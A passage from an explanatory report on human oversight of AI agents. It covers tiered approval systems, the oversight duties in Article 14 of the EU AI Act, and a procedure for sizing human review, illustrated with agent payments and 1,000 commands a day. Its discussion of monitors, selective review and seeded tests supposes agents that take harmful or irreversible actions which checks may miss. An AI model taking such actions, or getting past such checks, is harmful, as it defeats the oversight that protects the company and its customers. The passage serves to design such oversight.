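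Bengio and colleagues describe several systems that divide oversight into tiers. Besides OpenAI's Operator, they include Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can ask a person to confirm an action or hand over control so that the person can change its details. The software framework LangChain lets people approve, edit or reject each use of a tool, under rules that the company sets. Microsoft has argued for escalating only high-impact or uncertain actions. Singapore's government framework lists four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible effects, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user. Several companies have adopted tiers, which shows that the approach is practical but not that it stops more harm.

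Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes personally is compatible with its testers' poor results. An engineer who knows the live system and sees a few such changes a week is in a much better position to catch a problem than a paid tester clicking through prompts on an unfamiliar project. However, Anthropic hasn't published a test of such engineers.

### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, but it doesn't require a person to approve each action. The oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely.

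These powers allow for a system that acts first and a person who steps in later, since a person can reverse an output only after the system has produced it. The Act's recitals, which explain the purpose of its rules, support this reading. A passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya refers to helping the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene".

Article 14 also covers inattentive approval by requiring that overseers be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. This is a modest safeguard because, as the survey by Wu and colleagues suggests, overseers can be aware of this tendency and still not pay attention. A company whose staff approve everything unread would find it hard to argue that its oversight is effective.

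One paragraph of Article 14 does require human review before action, for remote biometric identification such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If each of them misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both. The benefit shrinks if the second person simply trusts the first. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It also requires people to confirm only the match, so they don't have to review every step the software took to find it.

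None of these duties applies yet. An amendment to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists a start date of 2 August 2028.

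Other laws may be stricter. Htin cites a California proposal that would require real-time monitoring and human approval before AI carries out actions in critical infrastructure. If a law requires approval of each action, a company has to provide it, and can use the evidence on reviewers to decide how many people it needs and what they should see.

### A decision procedure

A company can decide between total and selective review separately for each group of similar actions:

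1. List the actions that could do serious or permanent harm, including those that prepare for it, such as changing a supplier's bank details.
2. Take away any access the agent doesn't need, so that nobody has to review its use.
3. For each remaining group, multiply the number of actions by the time a proper check takes. If the total fits within the reviewers' measured limit and a mistake would cost more than the checks, send every action in the group to a person.
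4. Make sure that this person can see the facts needed to judge the action, and can refuse it without being penalised for the delay. If not, fix that before relying on the approval.
5. If a group is too large, add reviewers, slow the agent down, or use an automatic check and send only selected actions to a person. Audit a random sample of the rest.
6. Plant known bad actions before the selection step, count how many get through, and repeat the test whenever the agent or the check changes.

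### Eight payments a week

Suppose an agent prepares eight payments a week, averaging $20,000 each, and the company can't recover money sent to the wrong account. A proper check takes ten minutes and costs $10 in staff time. Reviewing all eight takes 80 minutes a week, which is well within one person's limit.

If one payment in 100 is wrong, the average loss without review is $200 per payment. At that rate, review pays for itself if it catches more than 5% of the wrong payments. If it catches 80%, it is worth its cost unless fewer than one payment in 1,600 is wrong, or roughly one every four years. The company could never confirm such a low rate from its own payments, so every payment should go to a person.

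A person should approve each payment but doesn't need to approve every step the agent takes to prepare it. To prepare eight payments, the agent may read hundreds of emails and invoices, and asking for approval to read each one would make the eight payment requests easy to miss. The agent should have access only to the files it needs and should not be able to release money. Any change to a supplier's bank details also needs approval, because it could redirect a later payment that looks normal.

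The reviewer should write down the payee, amount and account number from the invoice before looking at the agent's draft, so that the draft doesn't influence their judgment. If the account number is new, they should phone the supplier on a number already on file, which provides information that neither the agent nor an automatic check has. The company could test the reviewer by planting one bad payment a week and making sure it never reaches the bank. If the reviewer missed none for about seven months, this would show that they catch over 90% of such payments. Preparing one payment a month without the agent would keep the reviewer in practice.

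### One thousand commands a day

The company in the running example has one reviewer for 1,000 commands a day. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 33 hours, so the company would need at least five reviewers. With only one, it has to either rush through every command or check some of them properly.

The company should start human review with the commands that could do the most damage. If 20 commands a day are irreversible or change a live system, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each, or 100 minutes in total, and should see every one. Reviewing every command in this small group is in line with Anthropic's advice.

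The other 980 commands should run in a sandbox where possible and go through an automatic check. The reviewer might see the 80 that are most suspicious or furthest from what the user asked for, which would take another 160 minutes at two minutes each. That leaves 3 hours 40 minutes of an eight-hour day, enough to audit 44 unreviewed commands at five minutes each. After seven working days, the company would have audited just over 300. Even if none of them were harmful, the harm rate could still be as high as 1%, so the company also needs seeded tests of the whole system.

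If the test shows that the selected commands include few of the seeds, the company needs better selection or more reviewers. If a larger team that checks every command stops more of the seeds in total, and the company can pay for the team and tolerate the delays, it should review everything. If neither arrangement stops enough harm, the company should reduce what the agent can do.
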